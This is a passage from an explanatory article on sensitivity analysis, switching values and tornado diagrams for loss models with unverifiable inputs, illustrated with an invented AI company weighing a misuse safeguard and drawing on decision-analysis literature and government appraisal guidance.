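# Sensitivity analysis and value of information for risk models with unverifiable inputs

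## Loss models and the problem of inputs nobody can check

Sensitivity analysis studies how a model's output changes when its inputs change. Value-of-information analysis estimates how much it is worth to learn an input before making a decision. The main methods date from 1961 to the early 1990s, and people first used them for ordinary problems such as how much to bid on a contract. Both are now useful for risk models of advanced AI, where many of the inputs are guesses that nobody can test in time.

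### From inputs to a distribution of loss

A loss model is a formula or simulation that turns inputs into a distribution of loss. An input is any quantity that goes into the model. The simplest loss model multiplies three of them:

annual loss = attacks per year × probability that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

If a firm faces four attacks a year, each with a 10% chance of success, and each successful attack does $1 million of damage, its expected loss is $400,000 a year. That would be its average annual loss over many years if none of the three inputs changed.

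Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also define the risk from AI misuse as frequency times probability times harm. They split frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI might both draw in new attackers and speed up existing ones. They split probability into the steps of an attack and multiply the chances of the steps, so small changes in the guesses compound quickly. An intrusion that needs five steps, each with a 70% chance once the one before has worked, succeeds about 17% of the time. With an 80% chance at each step, it succeeds about 33% of the time.

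In practice nobody knows that the number of attacks is exactly four, so the analyst gives each input a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values and stores the result, and it usually repeats this many thousands of times. The stored results form the distribution of loss.

A very small version needs no computer. Suppose that each of the three inputs could be half its central value, the central value itself, or double it, and that these are equally likely. There are 27 combinations:

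| Annual loss | $50,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 | $1.6m | $3.2m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The median, the middle result when all 27 are sorted by size, is still $400,000. The mean, their sum divided by 27, is about $635,000. It is much higher than the median because doubling a loss of $400,000 adds $400,000 while halving it subtracts only $200,000, and the four largest results make up 47% of the total. A percentile is the value that a given share of the results do not exceed. The 95th percentile is $1.6 million, because 26 of the 27 results are at or below it. The variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. It is in squared dollars, which are hard to interpret, so people usually quote its square root, the standard deviation, which is about $670,000 here.

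The counts in the table rise and fall symmetrically, but the dollar value doubles from each column to the next. The smooth version of this shape is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. A lognormal with the same median and the same spread of logarithms as the table has a mean of about $650,000 and a 5% chance of exceeding $2 million.

In a paper on bidding for oil leases, reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, Capen, Clapp and Campbell explain why this shape turns up so often. Sums of many random quantities tend towards the bell curve, so products of many random quantities tend towards the lognormal, and the value of an oil field is a product (length, width, thickness, share recovered, value per barrel). They also warn that a lognormal cannot describe a quantity that could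 be either a gain or a loss, because negative numbers have no logarithm. A lognormal may therefore suit the damage from attacks, but not the net benefit of a safeguard (the loss it avoids minus its cost), which can be negative.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

A loss can be hard to predict for two different reasons, which Paté-Cornell (2025) illustrates with a die in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of one in six, and only the result of the roll is uncertain. Risk analysts call this aleatory uncertainty, or chance. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are uncertain, and this is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge.

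The spread in the table above comes entirely from not knowing the true input values. If the firm learned that the central values were the true ones, it would expect 0.4 successful attacks a year but still could not predict next year's bill. If attacks come independently and at a steady rate, about 67 years in 100 will have no successful attack, 27 will have one, and 6 will have two or more, at a cost of $2 million and up. The table shows none of this variation because every entry is a long-run yearly average. The 95th percentile of $1.6 million therefore means there is only a small chance that the *average* year costs more than that, and it is not the cost of a bad year, which would be higher.

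Published models can be misread in the same way. In the simulation that Murray and colleagues describe, each pass draws one value per input and adds no further randomness, so the spread of results reflects ignorance about the inputs but not luck. They mention a nested simulation, with one loop for each kind of uncertainty, but chose not to build it. They also concede that their method probably understates total risk where rare outcomes are extreme, and they would model such outcomes separately. This matters to anyone whom a single terrible year could ruin. Paté-Cornell points out more generally that a mean is not enough for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives extreme losses more weight than a plain average does.

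The distinction matters for sensitivity analysis because research can reduce lack of knowledge but not chance. Throwing a die a thousand times will show whether it is loaded, but will not reveal the next throw. When analysts vary the inputs of a loss model, or calculate the value of knowing one of them, they are always asking about lack of knowledge, which a study could in principle remove.

### The objection

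An input to a risk model is unverifiable if nobody can check its value against data before the decision is due. An insurer can look up how many offices burned down last year, but models of AI risk have many inputs that can't be checked this way. Murray and colleagues say that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI systems, and that this makes risk models hard to validate. Modellers use expert judgement in place of the missing data.

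Critics raise the serious objection that a model with a guessed input produces a guess, however much arithmetic comes in between. If the true number of attacks is ten times the expert's figure, the mean and every percentile are too low by a factor of ten, and the output doesn't show the error. Running a million simulations removes the noise of random sampling but doesn't correct the guess. Readers see "$635,000" and take it for a measurement. Paté-Cornell, who favours the quantitative method, calls expert opinions "both essential and controversial", and grants that some experts are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge and that others may bend their estimates towards the outcome they prefer.

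One defence of numerical estimates is that an expert who says AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is also guessing, and that the vaguer guess is harder to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damages. If the yearly figures then show no such rise, someone has to review the inputs. This is a good argument for writing numbers down, but it does little for someone who must decide before the figures come in. It is also weaker for AI than for most subjects, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, because AI capabilities and attack patterns are changing together, which makes it hard to say what caused what.

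Another defence is to have a second expert check the first. Murray and colleagues tested this on one of their cybersecurity reviewers. They secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities he had to assess and rewrote the reasoning to match. In one case they cut the chance that an attacker could collect the victim's files from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected to all three. The test was neat but small, with a single reviewer who had been warned that the scenario might contain false values. More importantly, it measured whether two experts agree. The team described the source material for those steps as weak, so there was no true value to compare either expert's estimates with. They acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

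Simulation cannot turn an unverifiable input into a known one, so the objection is valid to that extent. The model may still be useful for making a decision, because some of the guesses matter more than others, and an analyst can find out which.

Suppose that, in the small model, a safeguard costs $20,000 a year and would halve the firm's losses. The lowest annual loss among the 27 combinations is $50,000, so the safeguard saves at least $25,000 and is worth buying. The firm doesn't need to settle any of the three inputs, even if all of them are guesses. If the safeguard instead cost $150,000 a year, it would pay for itself only if the annual loss were above $300,000, which is true in 17 combinations and false in 10. The same guesses would then affect whether the firm should buy it.

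The first verdict depends on the ranges, which are also guesses. If the true loss could be as low as $5,000 a year, the safeguard is no longer a safe purchase. But experts who cannot say what the loss is may well agree on whether it could be that low, because that question is much narrower.

### Influential, uncertain, contested, decisive

To ask which inputs "matter" is to ask several questions at once. People use at least four properties interchangeably, and an input can have any one of them with little or none of the others:

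- Influential: a change in the input produces a large change in the output. If attacks come at a fixed rate per office, doubling the number of offices doubles the loss, yet the firm can simply count its offices.
- Uncertain: the plausible values cover a wide range. The legal bill after an attack might be $1,000 or $30,000, and everyone agrees on that range, but beside $1 million of damage it hardly shows.
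- Contested: informed people hold clearly different values. One engineer is sure that restoring a backup takes two hours and another is sure that it takes six, in a firm where an hour's delay costs fifty dollars.
- Decisive: plausible values lead to different best decisions. A safeguard will avoid $302,000 of losses, and the price will be somewhere between $300,000 and $304,000. The range is narrow and nobody disputes it, but buying pays at one end and not at the other.

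A decisive input is always at least a little uncertain, since a value known exactly cannot lead to two decisions. But it may not deserve much attention. In the last example, the firm loses at most $2,000 by choosing wrongly, so it would be foolish to spend $10,000 finding out the price in advance.

The two categories people most easily confuse are contested and uncertain. In the 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, two companies, Humble and ARCO, both bid on 55 tracts. According to the figures in the Capen paper, Humble's bids ranged from 0.03 to almost 17 times ARCO's. Part of that gap must come from bidding strategy and the profit each company wanted, but much of it came from disagreement about how much oil was there, and either company may have felt confident. A simulation can hide this kind of dispute. Murray and colleagues repeatedly choose an expert at random, draw from that expert's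 estimates, and combine the results into a single distribution. This sensibly keeps each expert's estimates together, but a reader who sees only the wide final distribution cannot tell whether the experts are all very uncertain or have split into two confident camps.

A 1966 paper by Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, gives another reason why width is a poor guide to importance (Howard and Matheson also reprint this paper). A company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from zero to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from zero to $2 million, with all values equally likely. (Howard gives no currency unit, so the dollars are only for illustration.) The best bid is $1.25 million. It wins three times in eight and leaves an average profit of $750,000 when it does, so the expected profit is about $281,000. Learning its own cost before bidding would raise that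 by about $10,000. Learning the rival's bid would raise it by another $281,000, or 27 times as much, although the range is only twice as wide. The company's cost is very uncertain, and every extra dollar of it takes a dollar from the profit on a contract the company has won, but the company can do little with the information. With the rival's bid, it would know whether it could expect to win at a profit and how high it could bid.

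Howard's paper belongs to a line of work that began a few years earlier. Raiffa (2007) recalls that reading Leonard Savage's book on the foundations of statistics convinced him that classical statistics was the wrong approach to making decisions. This led to *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000; first published in 1961), which applied utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling, including the question of what a sample is worth before anyone pays for it. Howard gave the idea a general form. He complained that Claude Shannon's information theory, developed for communications, considers only probabilities, so that news of losing one's whole fortune counts for no more than news of an unusual supper if the two are equally likely. Sensitivity analysis, the other half of the subject, came from mathematics. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation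 for nonlinear mathematical models*, a Russian paper that appeared in English in 1993, proved that a function of many inputs splits into parts that depend on one input, on two, and so on, and gave a Monte Carlo method for estimating how sensitive the function is to any group of inputs. His indices divide up the variance of a model's output without reference to a decision. They can therefore identify an influential input, or one whose uncertainty dominates the result, but finding a decisive one also requires a list of the options and what each would cost.

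## Stating the decision and finding where it flips

To find a decisive input, the analyst starts by listing the options, choosing a decision rule, and writing the net benefit of one option over another as a formula, before varying any inputs. Solving the formula for each input, with the others held at their means, gives its switching value, the value at which the best decision changes. For a small model this takes a few lines of algebra, and sometimes the decision needs no further analysis.

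### Options and rules

The list of options should include carrying on as now. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending and regulation, officials discard any option that would not meet the proposal's objectives. They always keep "business as usual", even if it fails that test, as the benchmark in the detailed comparison.

Leaving an option out of the analysis means it cannot be chosen, and can also hide switching values. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, compare three hypothetical systems for protecting against an extreme load. They cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million, and leave expected losses of €5.31 million, €0.84 million and €0.12 million. The middle system has the lowest total of cost and expected loss, €15.84 million. The losses are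 proportional to the damage per unit of excess load, which averages €30 million. Setting the totals equal shows that the middle system stays best as long as the damage per unit is between about €13 million and €83 million. Below that range the cheapest system is best, and above it the strongest. An analyst who omitted the strongest system would find only the lower boundary, and would conclude that the middle system stays best however high the damage per unit rises.

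A decision rule turns the forecast consequences of each option into a choice. Straub and colleagues use the standard rule from decision theory, which picks the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good the decision maker considers an outcome. If each dollar lost matters equally, regardless of how many have already been lost, this is equivalent to the expected-cost rule, which picks the option with the lowest sum of cost and expected loss.

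Governments use less tidy rules. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, sets out one in its *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025). Agencies may issue a regulation only if they have reason to conclude that its benefits justify its costs. In general, they must also identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each significant new one and offset its cost with savings. The repeal and offset requirements don't depend on the new regulation's benefits, so learning more about those benefits can't change whether the regulation meets them.

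HM Treasury warns officials against rejecting a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below a fixed number, such as two. Even a ratio below one may be acceptable if the proposal has large benefits that nobody can express in money. A switching value for the monetary part of such an appraisal marks the point where the net monetary benefit changes sign, but the final decision may change at a different value.

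### Switching values in official guidance

The current Green Book dates from February 2026, and HM Treasury has withdrawn earlier editions. It requires officials, at a minimum, to carry out a sensitivity analysis and calculate switching values for their preferred option. HM Treasury suggests asking what value of an input would make that option less attractive than another on the shortlist, and what value would make its net present social value (its discounted benefits to society minus its discounted costs) negative. The two answers can differ, as they would for the three protection systems, because another option may become more attractive well before the preferred option's net present social value falls to zero.

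HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) includes a full calculation for an imaginary project called Willow. Its benefits are worth £3,540,000 in present value. It needs an initial investment of £2,000,000, and its other costs come to £958,000, so the net value is £582,000. To find the switching value of the investment, the analyst sets the net value to zero and rearranges:

switching value = £3,540,000 − £958,000 = £2,582,000

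The project therefore stops being worthwhile if the investment overruns by more than 29%.

The same document has a conventional sensitivity analysis of Willow's equipment costs. If they are 20% higher than forecast, the net value falls to £507,000, and if they are 40% higher, to £432,000. The net value stays positive in both scenarios, but they don't show how large an overrun would bring it to zero. Each 20% overrun reduces the net value by £75,000, so the switching value is an overrun of about 155%. This figure is more useful, and it doesn't depend on the choice of scenarios.

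Whether 29% is a comfortable margin depends on how wrong such estimates usually are. Some kinds of spending have a record of past errors. HM Treasury, for example, cites an upper-bound adjustment of 66% for the capital cost of unusual civil engineering projects, to correct for planners' habitual optimism. If Willow were such a project, its margin would be too small. Most inputs to a model of AI risk have no comparable record, so people must judge the margin with less evidence.

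In the United States the same calculation is called threshold or break-even analysis. In Circular A-4, OMB instructs agencies to use it when a benefit or cost that they cannot quantify is likely to be important. The 2003 edition of the circular is in force, because OMB rescinded the 2023 replacement in early 2025. The NRC, which regulates civil nuclear power, gives the example of a regulation that costs $105 million a year and reduces pollution in rivers. The decision maker only has to judge whether the cleaner rivers are worth more than $105 million a year, without putting an exact price on them.

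This simplifies the problem, but if some informed people value the cleaner rivers at $50 million and others at $300 million, the break-even figure shows where they disagree without settling the matter. OMB therefore treats break-even figures as one aid to judgement among several. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein goes further, favouring them as the main test in most cases where agencies cannot quantify everything.

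### A worked example

This example and its figures are invented. An AI company is deciding whether to install a safeguard against misuse of its model. The safeguard would cost $30 million a year and halve the losses from misuse.

The company models its expected misuse loss as N × p × D, the same form as the small firm's annual loss. N is the number of attempts at serious misuse each year, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds with the model's help, and D is the damage from each success. The safeguard would not affect the company's other losses, O, such as those from outages and lawsuits.

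| Input | Mean | Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| N, attempts per year | 20 | 0.5 |
| p, probability of success | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| D, damage per success | $50 million | 0.8 |
| O, other losses per year | $100 million | 1.0 |

Each input has a lognormal distribution, and the four are independent, meaning that learning one would say nothing about the others. Sigma is the standard deviation of the input's logarithm. A sigma of 0.5 means that the true value has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.6 of the median, and a sigma of 1.2 widens that to a factor of 3.3. So the company has a fair idea of how many attempts to expect and a poor idea of how many will succeed. (A lognormal has no upper limit, so p could in principle exceed 1, but the chance of that here is less than one in 10,000.)

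Because the inputs are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means. The mean misuse loss is 20 × 0.02 × $50 million = $20 million a year. The net benefit of installing the safeguard is therefore:

net benefit = ½ × N × p × D − $30 million

At the means this is $10 million − $30 million = −$20 million, so under the expected-cost rule the company should not install it.

The net benefit reaches zero when N × p × D equals $60 million, which is three times its mean. If the other two inputs stay at their means, p would have to rise from 0.02 to 0.06, N from 20 to 60 attempts a year, or D from $50 million to $150 million. A modest error in any one of these guesses would not change the decision.

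The price of the safeguard also has a switching value, $10 million, which could matter if the company can negotiate. The safeguard's effectiveness has no switching value, because even a perfect safeguard would save only $20 million a year on average. At a price of $30 million, the company therefore does not need to know whether the safeguard would stop half of the losses or nearly all of them.

Each switching value assumes that the other inputs are right. If N, p and D are all too low, raising each by about 44% is enough to flip the decision, since 1.44 × 1.44 × 1.44 is roughly 3. Experts who underestimate one part of a new threat may well underestimate the rest, so a factor-of-three margin on each input is less reassuring than it looks.

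### Analysing the difference between the options

O, the company's expected loss from other causes, has no switching value either, because it is $100 million a year with or without the safeguard. The total expected cost, including the price of the safeguard, is $140 million if the company installs it and $120 million if it does not. If O were twice as large, the totals would be $240 million and $220 million, and installing would still be worse by $20 million.

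The general principle is to analyse the difference between the options rather than the total loss. An analyst who modelled only the total would find that O makes up five-sixths of it, and might spend the whole research budget on outages and lawsuits. That research might be useful for something else, such as setting the company's cash reserves, but it would not help anyone decide about the safeguard.

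HM Treasury applies the principle in several places. Officials should concentrate on valuing the costs and benefits most likely to distinguish between the options. They must leave out sunk costs, which can't be recovered whatever they decide. They should also ignore the boost that government spending gives to household incomes and hence to further spending, because almost any public spending has that effect, so it doesn't help them choose between proposals.

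O cancels only because the expected-cost rule adds all the costs together. Suppose instead that the company wanted to be 99% sure of keeping its *total* expected loss below $200 million a year. O alone has about a 12% chance of exceeding that, so neither option would satisfy this rule, and O would be the main quantity to investigate. An analyst therefore has to know the decision rule before deciding which quantities to leave out.

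### The same inputs under a different rule

Suppose now that the board worries more about misuse than about ordinary costs, and adopts a confidence rule. It will choose the cheapest option for which it is 99% confident that the expected misuse loss, N × p × D, is below $200 million a year. The inputs are the same as before.

The product of independent lognormals is also lognormal, and the square of its sigma is the sum of the squares of theirs: 0.25 + 1.44 + 0.64 = 2.33, which gives a sigma of about 1.53. Its median is the mean multiplied by e^(−2.33/2), or about $6.2 million. A loss of $200 million is 32 times the median, or 2.27 standard deviations above it on the logarithmic scale, so the probability of a larger loss is about 1.2%. With the safeguard, the loss exceeds $200 million only if it would otherwise have exceeded $400 million, which is 2.73 standard deviations above the median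 and has a probability of about 0.3%.

These percentages reflect the company's lack of knowledge about its inputs, and leave out the luck of any particular year.

Carrying on without the safeguard now fails the rule, because 1.2% exceeds the board's 1% limit. Installing it passes, so that becomes the recommendation, although nobody has learned anything new about misuse.

The switching values also change. To find them here, the analyst shifts the mean of one input, holding every sigma fixed and keeping the full distributions of the other inputs, because the decision rule depends on the whole distribution of the loss.

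| Input | Mean | Switching value, expected-cost rule | Switching value, confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 20 | 60 | about 18 |
| p | 0.02 | 0.06 | about 0.018 |
| D | $50 million | $150 million | about $46 million |
| Price of the safeguard | $30 million | $10 million | none |
| O | $100 million | none | none |

The mean of p would have to triple to change the company's decision under the expected-cost rule, but a fall of 8% is enough under the confidence rule. If one expert puts the mean at 1% and another at 3%, the choice between them would not affect the decision under the first rule but would determine it under the second. The confidence rule also has an upper boundary at about 0.037. If the mean of p is higher than that, the company fails the rule even with the safeguard, and has to find a stronger safeguard or withhold the model.

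The expected-cost rule depends only on the means of the inputs, while the confidence rule also depends on their spread. Doubling the sigma of p would not change the decision under the expected-cost rule, as long as the mean stayed at 0.02. Under the confidence rule, if the sigma of p were below about 1.07 instead of 1.2, the chance of exceeding $200 million would drop under 1%, and the company would not need the safeguard. Sigma is harder to estimate than a mean, which is already difficult, because few people have reliable intuitions about the standard deviation of a logarithm.

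The rule's loss limit and confidence level also have switching values. Without the safeguard, there is a 1% chance that the expected misuse loss is above about $217 million, so raising the limit to $220 million would restore the original verdict. Lowering the required confidence to 98.5% would do the same. A board that chose $200 million and 99% because they are round numbers has in effect made the decision by choosing them. Anyone presenting results under such a rule should therefore report how the results change when the limit moves slightly.

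It is not obvious which rule the company should use. Under the confidence rule, it spends $30 million a year to save $10 million on average, in effect paying the other $20 million to cut the chance of a very bad outcome from 1.2% to 0.3%. That may be worthwhile if such an outcome would ruin the company, or if most of the damage would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. HM Treasury accepts that risk-averse decision makers may reasonably turn down an option with a high but risky reward. It also cautions that confidence intervals and 90th percentiles often fail to capture rare, extreme outcomes. In the example, the 90th percentile of the misuse loss is only about $44 million, so a board that looked only at that figure would see no cause for concern.

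However, the confidence rule is crude. It treats an expected loss of $201 million the same as one of $2 billion, since both are breaches. Price matters only for choosing among options that pass, so the company would have to buy the same safeguard for $300 million if there were no cheaper way to comply. A utility function that gives large losses extra weight would avoid both problems, but the company would have to make another guess about how much extra weight to give them, and boards may find that harder to discuss than a limit in dollars.

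### When nobody has named a decision

Clients and public bodies often ask analysts how large a risk is without specifying a decision, and many people may use the resulting report. A sensitivity analysis can still rank the inputs by their influence on the estimate, but without options to compare, it cannot identify which inputs could change the decision.

Ranking inputs by how much they change the estimated risk can give a different order from ranking them by how likely they are to change the decision. Straub and colleagues describe the choice among three possible sites for storing nuclear waste underground in Switzerland. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Some geological factors may change that probability substantially without making a different site the best one, while others with a smaller effect may be more likely to change the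 choice. Estimating the probability at only one site would not have shown this difference.

The best remedy is to ask who will use the estimate and what they might do differently because of it. If nobody can say, the analyst can report the ranking as a ranking of influence and add a few simple switching values for decisions that readers might plausibly face. Under the expected-cost rule, a safeguard that costs C and removes a fraction f of the misuse loss is worth buying when the loss is greater than C divided by f. If the safeguard costs $30 million and removes half the loss, the switching value is $60 million, as in the example. Readers considering other safeguards can use their own figures.

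AI developers could supply the missing rule themselves, but their risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which they consider a risk tolerable, often do not allow the calculation. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in established practice, an organisation sets these criteria during planning, before it identifies or analyses any risks, and later compares its findings with them. They argue that emerging safety practices for the most advanced AI systems often depart from established frameworks. They also report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Without such a list, it is hard even to say what N, p and D refer to.

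Developers often state their criteria as capability thresholds instead. A company may promise stronger safeguards once its model can give substantial help to someone attempting a certain kind of attack. This is practical because the company can test for a capability, whereas it cannot observe a loss that has not happened yet. But such a threshold mainly concerns p and usually gives no number for it. In the worked example, "substantial help" could mean raising p to 0.018 or to 0.06, and a company whose model raised p to 0.03 would need to know which. To do the calculation, an analyst would need the developer to state the kind of loss it means, the amount it would tolerate, how confident it wants to be of staying below that amount, and how far cost may count against a safeguard.

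## Varying one input at a time

A switching value is the input value at which a decision changes, but it does not show whether the input could plausibly take that value. One-way analysis adds this information by varying one input across its plausible range while the others stay fixed. A tornado diagram, named for its funnel shape, shows the results as a bar chart with the widest bar on top.

### Building a tornado diagram

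The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a low and a high value for each input at the same two percentiles, such as the 5th and the 95th.
2. Hold all the other inputs at their means.
3. Calculate the net benefit at the low value and again at the high value.
4. Draw a horizontal bar between the two results, and sort the bars by length.
5. Draw a vertical line at the base result, where every input is at its mean, and another at zero, where the decision flips.

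The chart in *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008), a guide for business analysts, has a line only at the base result. It shows which inputs move the output, but a decision-maker also needs a line at zero.

A common shortcut in the first step is to change every input by the same percentage. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020), for example, raises each of four inputs by 10% in turn and compares the effects. In the safeguard example this would produce three identical bars, because N, p and D are multiplied together and raising any of them by 10% moves the net benefit from −$20 million to −$19 million. The company knows that its estimate of p is much rougher than its estimate of N, but the chart would not show this.

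With the 5th and 95th percentiles, the bars differ:

| Input | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Net benefit at 5th | Net benefit at 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.0014 | 0.070 | −$29.3m | +$5.0m |
| D | $9.7m | $135m | −$28.1m | −$2.9m |
| N | 7.8 | 40 | −$26.1m | −$9.9m |
| O | $12m | $314m | −$20.0m | −$20.0m |

Only the bar for p crosses zero, so p is the only input that could change the decision by itself within these ranges. O has no bar because the safeguard doesn't affect the company's other losses.

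The part of a bar beyond the zero line matters more than the bar's total length. The bar for p is about $34 million long, but $29 million of that is on the side where the company is right not to buy, so a very low p would only confirm the decision.

Whether a bar crosses zero also depends on the percentiles chosen for its ends. With the 10th and 90th, no bar crosses zero. With the 2.5th and 97.5th, the bars for p and D both do. The chance that each input is above its switching value is therefore worth printing next to the chart. Here it is about 6.5% for p, 3.8% for D and 0.7% for N. These figures do not depend on the chosen percentiles, but they still depend on the guessed distributions.

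If the analyst held N and D at their medians in the second step instead of their means, which are higher, the bar for p would end at about −$7.5 million and would not cross zero. The mean is the right choice under the expected-cost rule. Because the inputs are independent and the net benefit is a product minus a constant, each end of a bar is exactly the expected net benefit if the company learned that one value and nothing else. In a model with squares, caps or correlated inputs, the bar would only be an approximation.

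### Two inputs at once

A two-way table shows the output for combinations of two inputs. This one gives the net benefit in millions of dollars for p and D, with N at its mean. (The first and last rows and columns use unrounded percentiles.)

| p | D = $9.7m | D = $50m | D = $100m | D = $135m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0014 | −29.9 | −29.3 | −28.6 | −28.2 |
| 0.01 | −29.0 | −25.0 | −20.0 | −16.5 |
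| 0.02 | −28.1 | −20.0 | −10.0 | −2.9 |
| 0.04 | −26.1 | −10.0 | +10.0 | +24.1 |
| 0.070 | −23.2 | +5.0 | +40.1 | +64.8 |

One-way analysis covers only the row for p = 0.02 and the column for D = $50 million. Doubling either p to 0.04 or D to $100 million does not change the decision, but doubling both makes the safeguard worth buying.

The table also makes the disagreement easier to settle. The sign changes where p × D, the average damage per attempt including failed attempts, equals $3 million. Two experts who disagree about p and D may still agree that the average damage is below $3 million, and then their dispute doesn't affect the decision.

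If p and D are independent, the chance that both exceed their 95th percentiles is one in 400, so the $64.8 million in the bottom right corner is much less likely than the value at the end of a single bar.

Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, describe heatmaps, which replace the numbers with colours, as a way to keep a large table readable. They also point out that using tables soon becomes impractical, because every pair of inputs needs its own table. Three inputs need three tables, and ten need 45.

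### Changes that matter only together

If one of N, p and D is 1.5 times its mean (30 attempts a year, a success probability of 0.03 or damage of $75 million), with the others at their means, the net benefit is −$15 million. If any two are that high, it is −$7.5 million. If all three are, the misuse loss is $67.5 million and the net benefit is +$3.75 million, so the company should buy the safeguard.

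The tornado diagram cannot show this. Each change adds $5 million on its own, so a reader who added up the three effects would expect a net benefit of −$5 million. The other $8.75 million of the increase arises because the inputs multiply. Two-way tables would also miss the change of decision if they stopped at 1.5 times the mean.

Each of the three values is plausible on its own. The chance that an input is at least 1.5 times its mean is about 14% for N, 17% for p and 18% for D. If the inputs are independent, all three will be that high about once in 200 cases. The combination is more likely if the experts' errors tend to be in the same direction.

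The same thing happens in other kinds of models. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) analyzes a small Bayesian network, a model that links the probabilities of related events, for two medical tests and a disease. Changing the probability that either test alone is positive has little effect on the probability of disease, but raising both together increases it steeply.

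### The ball and the cube

In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) use a geometric argument to show how much one-way analysis leaves out as the number of inputs grows. They wanted to give modellers a convincing and possibly final case against changing one input at a time.

If each input is scaled so that its range has length one, the possible combinations of input values form a square for two inputs, a cube for three, and a higher-dimensional cube for more. The analyst moves from the centre along one axis at a time, by at most half a unit. These moves can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, and they all stay within the largest ball that fits in the cube.

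| Inputs | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 12 | 0.03% |

The ball's share of the cube falls as dimensions are added because the space outside the ball is in the corners. A square has four corners, a cube has eight, and a ten-dimensional cube has 1,024. The corners also get further from the centre, while the ball's radius stays at half a unit. The ball overstates what varying one input at a time covers, since those moves reach only a cross inside it.

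If N, p and D each vary between half and 1.5 times their means in the safeguard example, the combination that makes the safeguard worth buying is at one corner of the cube. Even at the ball's nearest point to that corner, each input is about 1.29 times its mean, the misuse loss is $42.8 million, and the net benefit is −$8.6 million.

The geometric argument is correct, but it can overstate how little an analyst knows about the model. Saltelli (2016) wrote of "a state of total blindness" about what a ten-input model does. That is too strong for a model whose formula fits on one line, because an analyst who can see that three inputs multiply can calculate the output at any corner. If the model only adds its inputs, the cross is enough to work out the output everywhere, including the unexplored 99.75%.

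A region of the cube can be important even if its volume is small. In the example, the safeguard is worth its cost in less than 0.1% of the cube, but that region still matters to the company. No method can fill a ten-dimensional cube, since trying just five values of each input would take almost ten million runs. Methods that vary all the inputs together do sample their combinations, so they can measure interactions formally. The geometry is most worrying for large simulations in which nobody knows how the inputs combine.

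### How often analysts rely on it

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed how researchers use these methods. They searched an academic database and found about 6,000 English-language journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords. They picked the 20 most cited in each of 19 fields, read 324 papers in all, and discarded 44 that contained no relevant analysis or varied only one input. For the remaining 280, they recorded whether the analysis varied inputs one at a time or together, and whether the model was linear, meaning that each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others.

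In one review of sensitivity analysis in published papers, 34% of the papers moved one input at a time and 41% used a global method, which varies the inputs together. In the other 25%, the method was unclear or there was no sensitivity analysis. Only 7% of the models were clearly linear, while 61% were clearly nonlinear and the rest were hard to classify. More than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. Medical papers commonly ran a Monte Carlo simulation of the overall uncertainty and then used a tornado diagram to study the inputs one at a time, although the simulation had already varied them together.

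The share of inadequate papers depends on how one counts. It is 42% in the abstract. In the conclusion it is up to 65%, or just over 20% if every model that was hard to classify is assumed to be linear. The 34% is the most straightforward figure because it is the share of papers in which the reviewers saw the method in use.

The evidence also does not fully support the word "false" in the title. The reviewers judged the methods without rerunning the models, so they don't know how many papers reached a wrong conclusion. The papers in the main review were highly cited, not a random sample. Saltelli and colleagues expect ordinary papers to be worse, which is plausible, but the main review did not test this.

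The newer review by Kozlova and Yeomans covers real options studies, which value the freedom to delay or change an investment. They examined 131 articles that mentioned sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 66% varied one input at a time, 22% varied two, and only four articles used a global method. Two-thirds tested between two and five inputs, leaving many of their models' assumptions untested. Researchers in this field specialise in uncertainty and use advanced mathematics, so a lack of technical skill is unlikely to be the only reason they rely on simple methods.

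### Other ways to misread the chart

*Ranges of unequal width.* Suppose one team gives the 10th and 90th percentiles of p while another gives the 1st and 99th percentiles of D. The bar for D would be more than twice as long as the bar for p and the only one to cross zero, although the company's beliefs had not changed. Readers can't see this from the chart unless the percentiles are printed at the ends of the bars, so they should ask for them if they are missing.

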